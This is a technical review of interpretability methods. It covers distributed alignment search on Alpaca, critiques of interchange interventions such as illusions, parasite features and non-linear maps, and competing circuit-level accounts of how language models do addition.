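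Under the left boundary algorithm, the stored value is "false" for the base and "true" for the source. If we replace "false" with "true", the price of 1.00 passes the lower check, and it is also below 6.00, so the answer changes to yes. Under the midpoint algorithm, the swap moves the midpoint from 4.00 to 5.50. The price is then 4.50 from the midpoint, but half the distance between the base's bounds is 2.00, so the answer stays no. The answer also stays no under bracket identity, because 1.00 is not between 3.00 and 8.00.

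This swap would also expose activations that merely hold the final answer. Replacing one "no" with another could not produce a "yes".

### Distributed alignment search

To make this swap in Alpaca, a researcher has to know which activations hold the stored value. The residual stream at each position is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and any one value may be spread across all of them. Geiger and colleagues had to rotate the activations of their two-unit AND network before swaps would work. They developed *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to learn a suitable rotation automatically.

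1. Choose a layer and a token position.
2. Multiply the activation there by a rotation matrix $R$, and reserve a block of the rotated coordinates for one of the algorithm's values.
3. Run the network on the base and the source, replace the base's block with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the network's answer with the one the algorithm predicts for the same swap, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to make that answer more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.
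5. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts, then measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs.

If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations, the swap in step 3 is

$$h^* = R^{-1}\big[(1-M)\circ R\,h_b + M\circ R\,h_s\big]$$

Here $M$ is a list with a 1 for each coordinate in the block and a 0 for every other coordinate, and $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

In the original method, the researcher has to choose the size of the block, and trying every size up to 4,096 would take too long. Wu and colleagues' version, *Boundless DAS*, learns the size as well. It lets the entries of $M$ take values between 0 and 1 during training. For a block between the boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$, entry $k$ is

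$$M_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{k-b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-k}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

As training goes on, $\beta$ shrinks towards zero and the entries approach 0 or 1. In the successful searches, each value ended up with 5% to 10% of the dimensions, or about 200 to 400.

None of this requires a list of important heads, because the search can succeed without identifying which components wrote the value into the residual stream. For the same reason, a successful search doesn't support a claim about which components wrote it.

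### How well the algorithms fitted

Wu and colleagues ran the search at seven layers and at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. They used three random seeds and kept the best result.

| Algorithm | Its prediction for the example swap | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Yes | 90% | About 50% |
| Left and right boundary | Yes | 86% | About 50% |
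| Midpoint distance | No | 70% | About 60% |
| Bracket identity | No | 72% | About 60% |

The two boundary algorithms fit much better than the other two, and the gap is wider than it appears from the raw scores because the other two have a higher baseline. The boundary algorithms are also compatible with each other, since an algorithm that stores both checks also stores the lower one.

One of the best alignments for the boundary checks was at layer 10, just after the price. Scores dropped over the next few tokens and were high again at the final token in later layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca computes the checks early and later copies the results to the end of the prompt. That is a wiring claim, and testing it would require path patching, which the study doesn't include.

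The alignments also worked on new kinds of prompt. A rotation learned with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 had an IIA of 94% with those bounds and 95% with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. For the algorithm with two checks, IIA fell only from 86% to 83% when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction, or told Alpaca to answer "True" or "False". The alignments at the final token in the last few layers transferred less well to the new answer words, so those activations probably encode the word Alpaca is about to write.

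As a further control, Wu and colleagues ran the search on the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights. The best alignment had an IIA of 69%, barely above the 66% that comes from always giving the most common answer. Its IIA fell to 0% on the new kinds of prompt and on a second random model.

These results are good evidence that Alpaca has directions that affect its answer the way the boundary checks would. They support only a coarse algorithm claim, because they don't show how Alpaca decides that 1.00 is less than 2.00. It might compare digits, subtract, or do something else.

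### Swaps that activate a dormant pathway

A swap can produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this happens when a search combines two unrelated directions.

Suppose a layer has two activations, $d$ and $s$, and the rest of the network reads only $s$. On prompt A they are $(1, 0)$ and on prompt B they are $(-1, 0)$. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is the same for both. Copying either one from A into B therefore changes nothing. But suppose we swap along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, by giving B's activation the position along $v$ that A's has:

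$$(-1, 0) + \big[v\cdot(1,0) - v\cdot(-1,0)\big]\,v = (-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (0, 1)$$

Now $s$ is 1 and the output changes. The swap appears to have transferred a value that the network uses, but in ordinary runs the difference between the prompts never affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*, because the swap creates the effect by activating a dormant pathway.

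Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. DAS picked out a direction inside an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of a name, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit Wang and colleagues described. MLP layers are usually four times as wide as the residual stream, so the matrix that writes their output must discard at least three quarters of their dimensions, and there are many directions like $d$. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem, and found a direction there for the same position information that passed further tests. The Alpaca study also searched full-width layer representations rather than the neurons inside an MLP layer, so this version of the objection applies less to it.

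*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by the developers of DAS, argues that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. It attributes the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their alignments.

The reply is right that a direction can be genuine even if later layers ignore part of it. Suppose the activations were $(1, 1)$ on prompt A and $(-1, -1)$ on prompt B. The signal would lie along the same diagonal, and later layers would still ignore $d$, but the swap would be legitimate because $s$ carries the signal in ordinary runs. In these two small examples, swapping $s$ alone distinguishes the genuine case from the illusory one, because it changes the output only in the genuine case.

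### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a search can find a feature that the network doesn't have by linking one direction that separates the inputs to another that steers the output. The problem doesn't require a direction that the network ignores completely.

They demonstrated this with a deliberately absurd algorithm, in which male subjects take singular verbs ("the man next to the counter is") and female subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). A competent English model has no reason to do this, but Pythia-1B represents the subject's gender and has directions that favour plural verbs. An alignment map that combined the two let the gender of the subject in the source sentence control the verb.

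Rotations alone had weaker and less consistent effects than maps that could also stretch two of the rotated dimensions. The example with $d$ and $s$ suggests why. If the prompts differ only in $d$, a swap along a rotated direction can move $s$ by at most half the distance between the prompts, while a map that also stretches can move $s$ as far as needed.

The same kind of map produced a result in Llama 3.1 8B that looks more convincing. A plausible algorithm for two-digit addition stores whether the ones column carries. If the model uses this algorithm, replacing the stored carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not find a stored value that behaves this way, but the more flexible map did.

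Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions the map had found. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The small drop suggests that the model doesn't need these dimensions to add, although other parts may have compensated. A further test gives stronger evidence, because the researchers could use the same carry signal to shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which is not how carrying works. Llama may still store a carry somewhere, perhaps in a nonlinear form, but these swaps aren't evidence for it.

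### A map that can fit any algorithm

Some of the same researchers had already shown that more flexible maps create a more general problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction on the map, a network can match every algorithm that solves its task. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them, as with all finite strings of text.
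- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's values in the right order, with at least one dimension to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. There are only countably many inputs, so only countably many activations occur in ordinary runs. The map can therefore give each activation a code in which any one coordinate is enough to identify the whole activation, and so the input.

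In the example swap, one coordinate now comes from the source (a price of 9.00) and the rest come from the base (a price of 1.00). This mixture identifies both prompts and never occurs in an ordinary run, so the map can translate it back into any unused activation. The proof uses an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. Alpaca must output "yes" from that activation for the left boundary algorithm and "no" for the midpoint algorithm. Every swap then succeeds because the map does the algorithm's computation.

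The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that a researcher could learn it from examples. To test whether it could be learned, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task. The algorithm stores which of the two names appears again and answers with the other.

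The learned maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models, which can't do the task. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task. The 410M model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers had a near-perfect IIA from the start of training to the end. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it can't explain these results. They show that learned maps can give misleading results in practice even where the proof doesn't apply.

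One algorithm that Sutter and colleagues proposed was harder to fit. It stores the exact value of the first item in the task of judging whether two pairs of items have the same relation. IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map, probably because the reversible network was too small.

Rotations did much better as a test. In Pythia-410M, their IIA rose with the model's own accuracy and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn some of the task. The best IIA for Alpaca, 90%, is also higher than the model's accuracy of 85%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to swaps that put the model in a better state. That is possible, but their rotation has 16.8 million entries and was trained on the answers, so it may also account for some of the improvement.

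### Which maps should count?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes the choice of map part of its definition of implementing an algorithm. A network implements an algorithm if we can translate its activations into new variables and then group those variables, ignoring some of them, so that interventions on the groups have the effects the algorithm predicts. The translation must be reversible and belong to an allowed class, such as rotations. If the class includes every reversible function, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that the definition rules out almost nothing.

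A small circuit illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a procedure checks whether the items in one pair match, does the same for a second pair, and then checks whether the two results agree. Suppose also that a circuit checks the first pair and computes the final answer, but never stores a result for the second pair. We can recover that result, because the items in the second pair match exactly when the first result and the final answer agree. This recovery is a reversible translation, so under a permissive rule the circuit implements the procedure.

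However, the translated circuit is awkward to intervene on. To set the first pair's result to "same", a researcher has to fix one value and rewrite the rule for the final answer so that it depends only on the second pair. Geiger and colleagues leave open whether such a circuit should count. They argue that the choice of allowed translations depends on what the explanation is for, and they give particular weight to generalisation and prediction.

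Wu and colleagues also say that a stored value *represents* something only if it carries the information, the system uses that information, and the value can be wrong. The last condition suggests a way to explain errors. If Alpaca wrongly says yes to a price of 1.00, the cause could be a lower-bound check that came out true when it should have been false. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the algorithm with two checks still had an IIA of 71%. They take this as a sign that Alpaca used the same checks and narrowly missed the right answer, but they left a detailed model of its errors for later work.

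### Testing the map

The most direct remedy is to limit the alignment map and report how IIA changes as the map becomes more flexible. A score of 95% from a rotation is stronger evidence than the same score from an eight-layer network. But simple maps can miss values that a network stores nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. A compromise would be to allow linear maps but limit how much they can stretch vectors. When Sun and Toneva compare networks, they require that their linear maps never make a vector longer. Applying the same limit to an alignment map in both directions would prevent the amplification that helped the parasite features.

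Running the same search on an untrained network shows how much of the score the map can produce alone. The Alpaca study did this only at the first layer, although one of its best alignments was at layer 10. Searching the untrained network at layer 10 would have been a fairer control.

The map should also work on inputs that differ from its training examples in a relevant way, not just on new pairs of prompts. Sutter and colleagues' maps did well on new prompts with names from the training set but failed on prompts with new names. Alpaca's alignments passed comparable tests with new bounds and new answer words, which is some of the best evidence in their favour.

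Researchers can also check whether a swap produces activations unlike those in ordinary runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) separates harmless differences, in directions that don't affect the output, from pernicious ones that can activate hidden pathways. The check would catch the example in which $s$ becomes 1 when it is normally always 0. It might miss a parasite feature, because the steering direction may be active on other inputs, and the swap can produce an activation that looks normal.

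None of these checks fully rules out a parasite feature in Alpaca. Suppose one direction separates prices above the lower bound from prices below it, and an unrelated direction steers between yes and no. A map that links them would pass every swap of the lower-bound check:

| Base price | Source price | Effect of the linked directions | Answer the algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lower bound | Above the lower bound | Push towards yes | Yes |
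| Above the lower bound | Below the lower bound | Push towards no | No |
| Same side as the source | Same side as the base | No push | Unchanged |

The first row works because a price below the lower bound is always below the upper bound too, so Alpaca could represent the check without using it and still give the predicted answers. This seems less likely than in the gender example, where the word itself indicates the subject's gender. Alpaca has to compare two numbers to determine whether a price is above the lower bound, and it would be odd to do that and not use the result. The transfer to "True" and "False" also rules out a steering direction that works only for the words "yes" and "no".

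Ablating the directions that DAS found would be a better test. If Alpaca uses them, its accuracy on the price task should fall much more than when researchers remove random directions from the same layer. Wu and colleagues report no such ablation. Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* page is inconsistent about whether they need one. Its rule requiring interchange interventions doesn't mention ablation, but a table on the same page lists both ablation and weight analysis as requirements. Weight analysis suits the table's example, a claim about one attention head, but the Alpaca study makes no claim about heads. Ablation is still worth requiring, because it cast doubt on Llama's apparent carry.

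## Arithmetic in large language models: useful component maps, disputed algorithms

The Alpaca study fitted an algorithm to a language model without listing the components that carry it out. Research on arithmetic has also produced the opposite, a map of components that is useful even though nobody knows what procedure they follow.

### Predicting which problems a model will get wrong

Language models are much better at "44 + 22 =" than at "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this difference shows up in the components of 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4%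 for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

They paired each problem with a version that had its signs reversed, such as 44 + 22 with 44 − 22, and looked for the MLP neurons that push the model from the second answer towards the first. Patching every neuron separately would take too long, so they used *attribution patching*, which estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

$$\text{score}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

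$a_i(x)$ and $a_i(x')$ are neuron $i$'s activations at the last prompt position on the original and reversed problems. $M$ measures how strongly the model prefers the first answer to the second. Both answers are the model's own, right or wrong, so the method doesn't require the correct answers.

A model's *numeric circuit* is the top 1% of neurons for problems written in digits. De Varda and colleagues compared it with the circuit for each language by dividing the number of neurons in both circuits by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.005. Even for English, only about a quarter of the neurons in one circuit are also in the other.

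Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the correlation for Italian (0.47) was not statistically significant. The sample was only thirteen models, and larger models might have both more overlap and higher accuracy for unrelated reasons. Comparing problems within one model avoids this difficulty. For each problem, the researchers added up the scores of the neurons in the numeric circuit. The total tended to be higher for problems the model got right, with median correlations of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. Accuracy was close to zero when the total was low, but a high total did not guarantee a correct answer.

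These scores are estimates, so de Varda and colleagues also patched the numeric circuit directly. The more a patch restored the model's preference for the original answer, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and larger than the correlation for random neurons.

Researchers can therefore use a component map to predict when a model is likely to fail. In Llama 3.1 8B, the map predicted success at least as well as classifiers trained on 2,000 labelled problems. However, the model's uncertainty about its next token, which is easier to measure, explained slightly more of the variation in English (11.9% against 11.0%) and much more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%). Adding the map to this measure still improved the prediction.

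De Varda and colleagues write that "we cannot infer the computations that those units support". The prediction would work equally well whether the neurons carry digits, look up memorised answers or do something else. But without knowing the procedure, researchers can't use the map to predict which wrong answer the model will give.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same arithmetic problems as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found later-layer neurons that mattered in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

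They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, rather than from separate circuits. But they copied activations from the layers where the answer first becomes readable, so the patch may have copied over an answer that was already computed. The result shows that the same neurons can write the answer in every format. The failed run might still have gone wrong earlier, for example while the model was interpreting the word problem.

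### Maps made before training

Some researchers use component maps to decide which parts of a model to train. They find the components that matter for a task, then freeze the rest to protect the model's other abilities. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Navigating by Old Maps* by training Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on science questions. Their components were whole weight matrices, such as an attention head's query matrix. They compared training only the 800 components on the map, training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices, and training the whole model.

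Training only the mapped components worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training randomly chosen ones. The benefit therefore seems to come from changing fewer weights, whichever ones they are. None of the trained versions was better at arithmetic than the original model, so this was a hard case for any method.

The map may have failed because training changes which components matter. If $I_\theta(i \to j)$ is the effect of patching the connection from component $i$ to component $j$ in a model with weights $\theta$, the distance between the circuits before and after training is

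$$\sum_{i,j}\big|I_\theta(i\to j) - I_{\theta'}(i\to j)\big|$$

Chen and colleagues also divide the distance by a factor that makes tasks comparable. The distance grew during training even for tasks the model had already mastered, and attention components changed much more than MLP components.

They then trained the whole model, mapped the result, and used that map to restart training from the original weights. This improved performance on both arithmetic and science questions. The method isn't practical, because it requires training the model before mapping it, but the result supports the view that the earlier map was out of date. A larger map made before training also did better than random components, perhaps because it included more of the parts that became important later.

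Old maps may work better for factual knowledge, which Chen and colleagues associate with MLP layers. When they trained a model to forget facts about biology, it forgot slightly more with the map (73.6%) than with random components (71.6%). For a task that depends on induction heads, the difference was even smaller, at 95.5% and 95.2%.

These results don't contradict de Varda and colleagues, who used each map to predict the behaviour of the same model without changing its weights. After further training, they would need a new map to be sure of their predictions. Their maps cover only MLP neurons and might stay accurate longer than maps of attention heads, but a neuron's role can change even if the weight matrix is stable.

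### A bag of heuristics

The best-known claims about the algorithms language models use for arithmetic differ even on whether there is a single algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that models use a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that individual MLP neurons carry out. A neuron might be active when the first number is even, or when the answer is between 150 and 180. Many of these neurons directly raise the logits of answers that fit their rule.

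For "36 + 59 =", suppose one neuron favours answers from 90 to 99, another favours multiples of 5, and a third favours odd numbers. If each adds one point, 95 gets three points and no other number gets more than two. More generally, the neurons' direct contribution to the logit of an answer $r$ is

$$\sum_n h_n(a,b)\,v_n(r)$$

where $h_n(a,b)$ is how active neuron $n$ is for the numbers $a$ and $b$, and $v_n(r)$ is how much it raises the logit of $r$ per unit of activation.

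Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, and GPT-J 6B. In Llama 3 8B, they found a circuit with 96% faithfulness and showed that about 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for high faithfulness. They compared the prompts that most activated each neuron with the prompts that satisfied each rule. For each of the four arithmetic operations, 91% of the top 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule.

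Ablating all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, from a starting accuracy of 95%, and by less on other prompts. This is good evidence that neurons with a particular activation pattern help with the corresponding sums.

The 96% comes from dividing the right answer's logit by the highest logit, then adjusting for the score of a fully ablated model. This is not the share of sums the circuit gets right. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 95%, although the model would give the wrong answer. The 91% depends on which rules Nikankin and colleagues thought to include, and they acknowledge that people chose these categories.

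Despite the paper's title, someone could program the bag of heuristics as a procedure that checks which rules apply, adds up their contributions and chooses the answer with the highest total. The paper rejects the idea that the model uses a single general method for addition. The ablations test whether the neurons matter where their rules apply, but not whether a program made from the rules alone would work. Testing that would require replacing each neuron's activation with the value its rule predicts, much as Nanda and colleagues replaced neurons with formulas in their small network.

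### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that the activations for a number $a$ follow a generalised helix, made of a straight line and four circles:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big]$$

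The matrix $C$ turns these nine values into a vector in the residual stream. The number goes once round each circle every $T$ steps. To add two numbers, the model combines their helices into a helix for the sum, as in the trigonometric procedure for small networks. For 36 + 59, the angles on the four circles are:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
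| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

The straight line can then separate 95 from 195. Suppose the model scores each answer by how close it is to 95 on the four circles, weighted equally. 95 itself scores 4, while 94 and 96 score only 1.12. But 85 and 105 score 3.81, because they match 95 on three circles and are fairly close on the fourth.

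GPT-J's mistakes follow this pattern. Its wrong numerical answers are 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. The low answers were not significantly more common when the last digits required a carry, so Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the problem in how the model turns the helix into an answer.

To test the representation, they gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, then replaced that number's activations with the helix formula's values for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's logit by 7.21, or 86% of the 8.34 increase from copying in the original number's real activations. A polynomial formula raised it by 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no meaningful effect.

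"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" also traces the steps through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers being added to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough to answer 80% of prompts correctly. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with formulas made of linear and periodic terms preserved about three quarters of that performance.

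However, the formulas include waves in $a+b$, so for some neurons they already contain the sum and don't test how the model calculates it. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they couldn't isolate the step that turns two helices into one. Their results are good evidence for the helix as a representation and for the order of the steps, but the trigonometric calculation in the middle remains a hypothesis.

The evidence was also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that adds best. It got 98.0% of the sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J, but the helix for the sum had less effect on its answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

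### Last digits and approximate size in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic traced the sum 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models from 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the calculation splits into parallel paths, one of which works out the last digit. In that path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which leads to features for answers ending in 5.

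The other paths estimate the answer's size with varying precision. On one path, features for the approximate sizes of 36 and 59 lead to a feature for sums near 92. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

The lookup step is necessary because a single feature can't recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active above some threshold. If $u(a)$ and $w(b)$ are the contributions of the two numbers, its total input is $f(a,b) = u(a)+w(b)$, and so

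$$f(40,55) + f(50,45) = f(40,45) + f(50,55)$$

If the feature is active for both 40 + 55 and 50 + 45, which equal 95, it must also be active for at least one of 40 + 45 and 50 + 55, which equal 85 and 105. So it can't respond only to sums of 95. The same limit applies to simple neurons like GPT-J's if they receive only separate information about the two numbers. A neuron that picks out a narrow range of answers needs an earlier step that combines the two numbers, and a list of heuristics doesn't explain that step.

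Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the sign of groups of features. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" changed Haiku's answer to 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. Disrupting the approximate-size features for the two numbers left the last-digit path mostly intact.

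These interventions support the claim that the model handles size and last digit on separate paths. They give weaker support for the steps within the last-digit path, because only one of the two answers was consistent with them. The connections between features have a similar structure for other two-digit sums, but Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams explain.

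### The replacement model

The diagrams describe a *replacement model*, which Ameisen and colleagues built to make Haiku's calculations easier to follow. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a separate network with up to 30 million features, to predict the outputs of Haiku's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to that layer's MLP output and all later ones. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

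$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} D_{k\to\ell}\,a_k$$

where $a_k$ lists the activations of the features that read from layer $k$, and $D_{k\to\ell}$ converts them into a contribution to layer $\ell$. Training penalises both inaccurate predictions and having many active features.

The transcoders' predictions of MLP outputs are approximate. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a smaller, 18-layer model, replacing the MLP outputs with the best transcoder's predictions left the next token unchanged on 50% of prompts in a set that excluded easy ones.

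To study one prompt, the researchers make a local version of the replacement model. They add the missing part of each MLP output back in and fix the attention patterns at the values from the original run. The local version then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. It would do so even if the features were connected wrongly, so the match isn't evidence for the paths in the diagram.

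The algorithm claim relies on the replacement model, so it also assumes that connections between that model's features correspond to causal connections in Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues call this correspondence *mechanistic faithfulness* and say that accurate predictions don't guarantee it. For instance, because one feature can write to many layers, the replacement model may collapse a chain of steps in Haiku into a single step.

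They tested the assumption by making the same changes in a model and its local replacement. The effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers. The interventions on 36 + 59 are better evidence than the diagram because they changed Haiku's own activations. But they relied on the transcoder's features and kept the attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain what determines which information Haiku moves to the last position.

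### Do the three accounts conflict?

They can't all be about different models, because Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Some of the disagreement comes from the level of detail. Suppose a neuron reads the circle with period 10 and is active when

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi(a+b-5)}{10}\right) > 0.9$$

It responds to sums ending in 5 and no others. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading the helix, while Nikankin and colleagues would describe it as a rule about remainders. Likewise, a neuron that reads the circle with period 100 can respond to sums from 90 to 100, which looks like a rule about ranges. (It would also respond to sums from 190.)

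Ameisen and colleagues see similar connections, describing their features as high- and low-precision versions of the helix method and their diagram as a "Graph of Heuristics". But some of Haiku's features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit a wave description, so the helix may leave out part of the calculation. None of the accounts includes a separate carry like the one Sutter and colleagues looked for in Llama 3.1 8B. The circle with period 100 and the estimate of size both handle the tens digit without one.

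The accounts differ on whether the computation happens in ordered steps. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules, although some of the neurons they identify pass information to later layers instead of promoting answers directly. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's MLP layers 14 to 18 act mostly through later layers. This is evidence for an intermediate representation of the sum. In Haiku, lookup features also come before the features for sums.

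It is also unclear whether models combine digits with one general operation or look up a separate entry for each pair. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, says that a unified understanding "remains open". Naganna and colleagues found that the shared neurons in their Llama models fitted the same types of heuristic in all three formats. But they classified the neurons using Nikankin and colleagues' scheme, so the result can't show whether a helix would describe the neurons better.

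A more direct test would compare 36 + 59 with 37 + 58 in the same model. Both sums equal 95, but the numbers being added end in different digits. A researcher could ablate the neurons that respond most strongly to numbers ending in 6 and 9, then measure how much accuracy drops on each sum. If those neurons hold an entry for 6 + 9, the model should do worse on 36 + 59 but still solve 37 + 58. If they help build a circle that the model uses for every sum, it should do worse on both.
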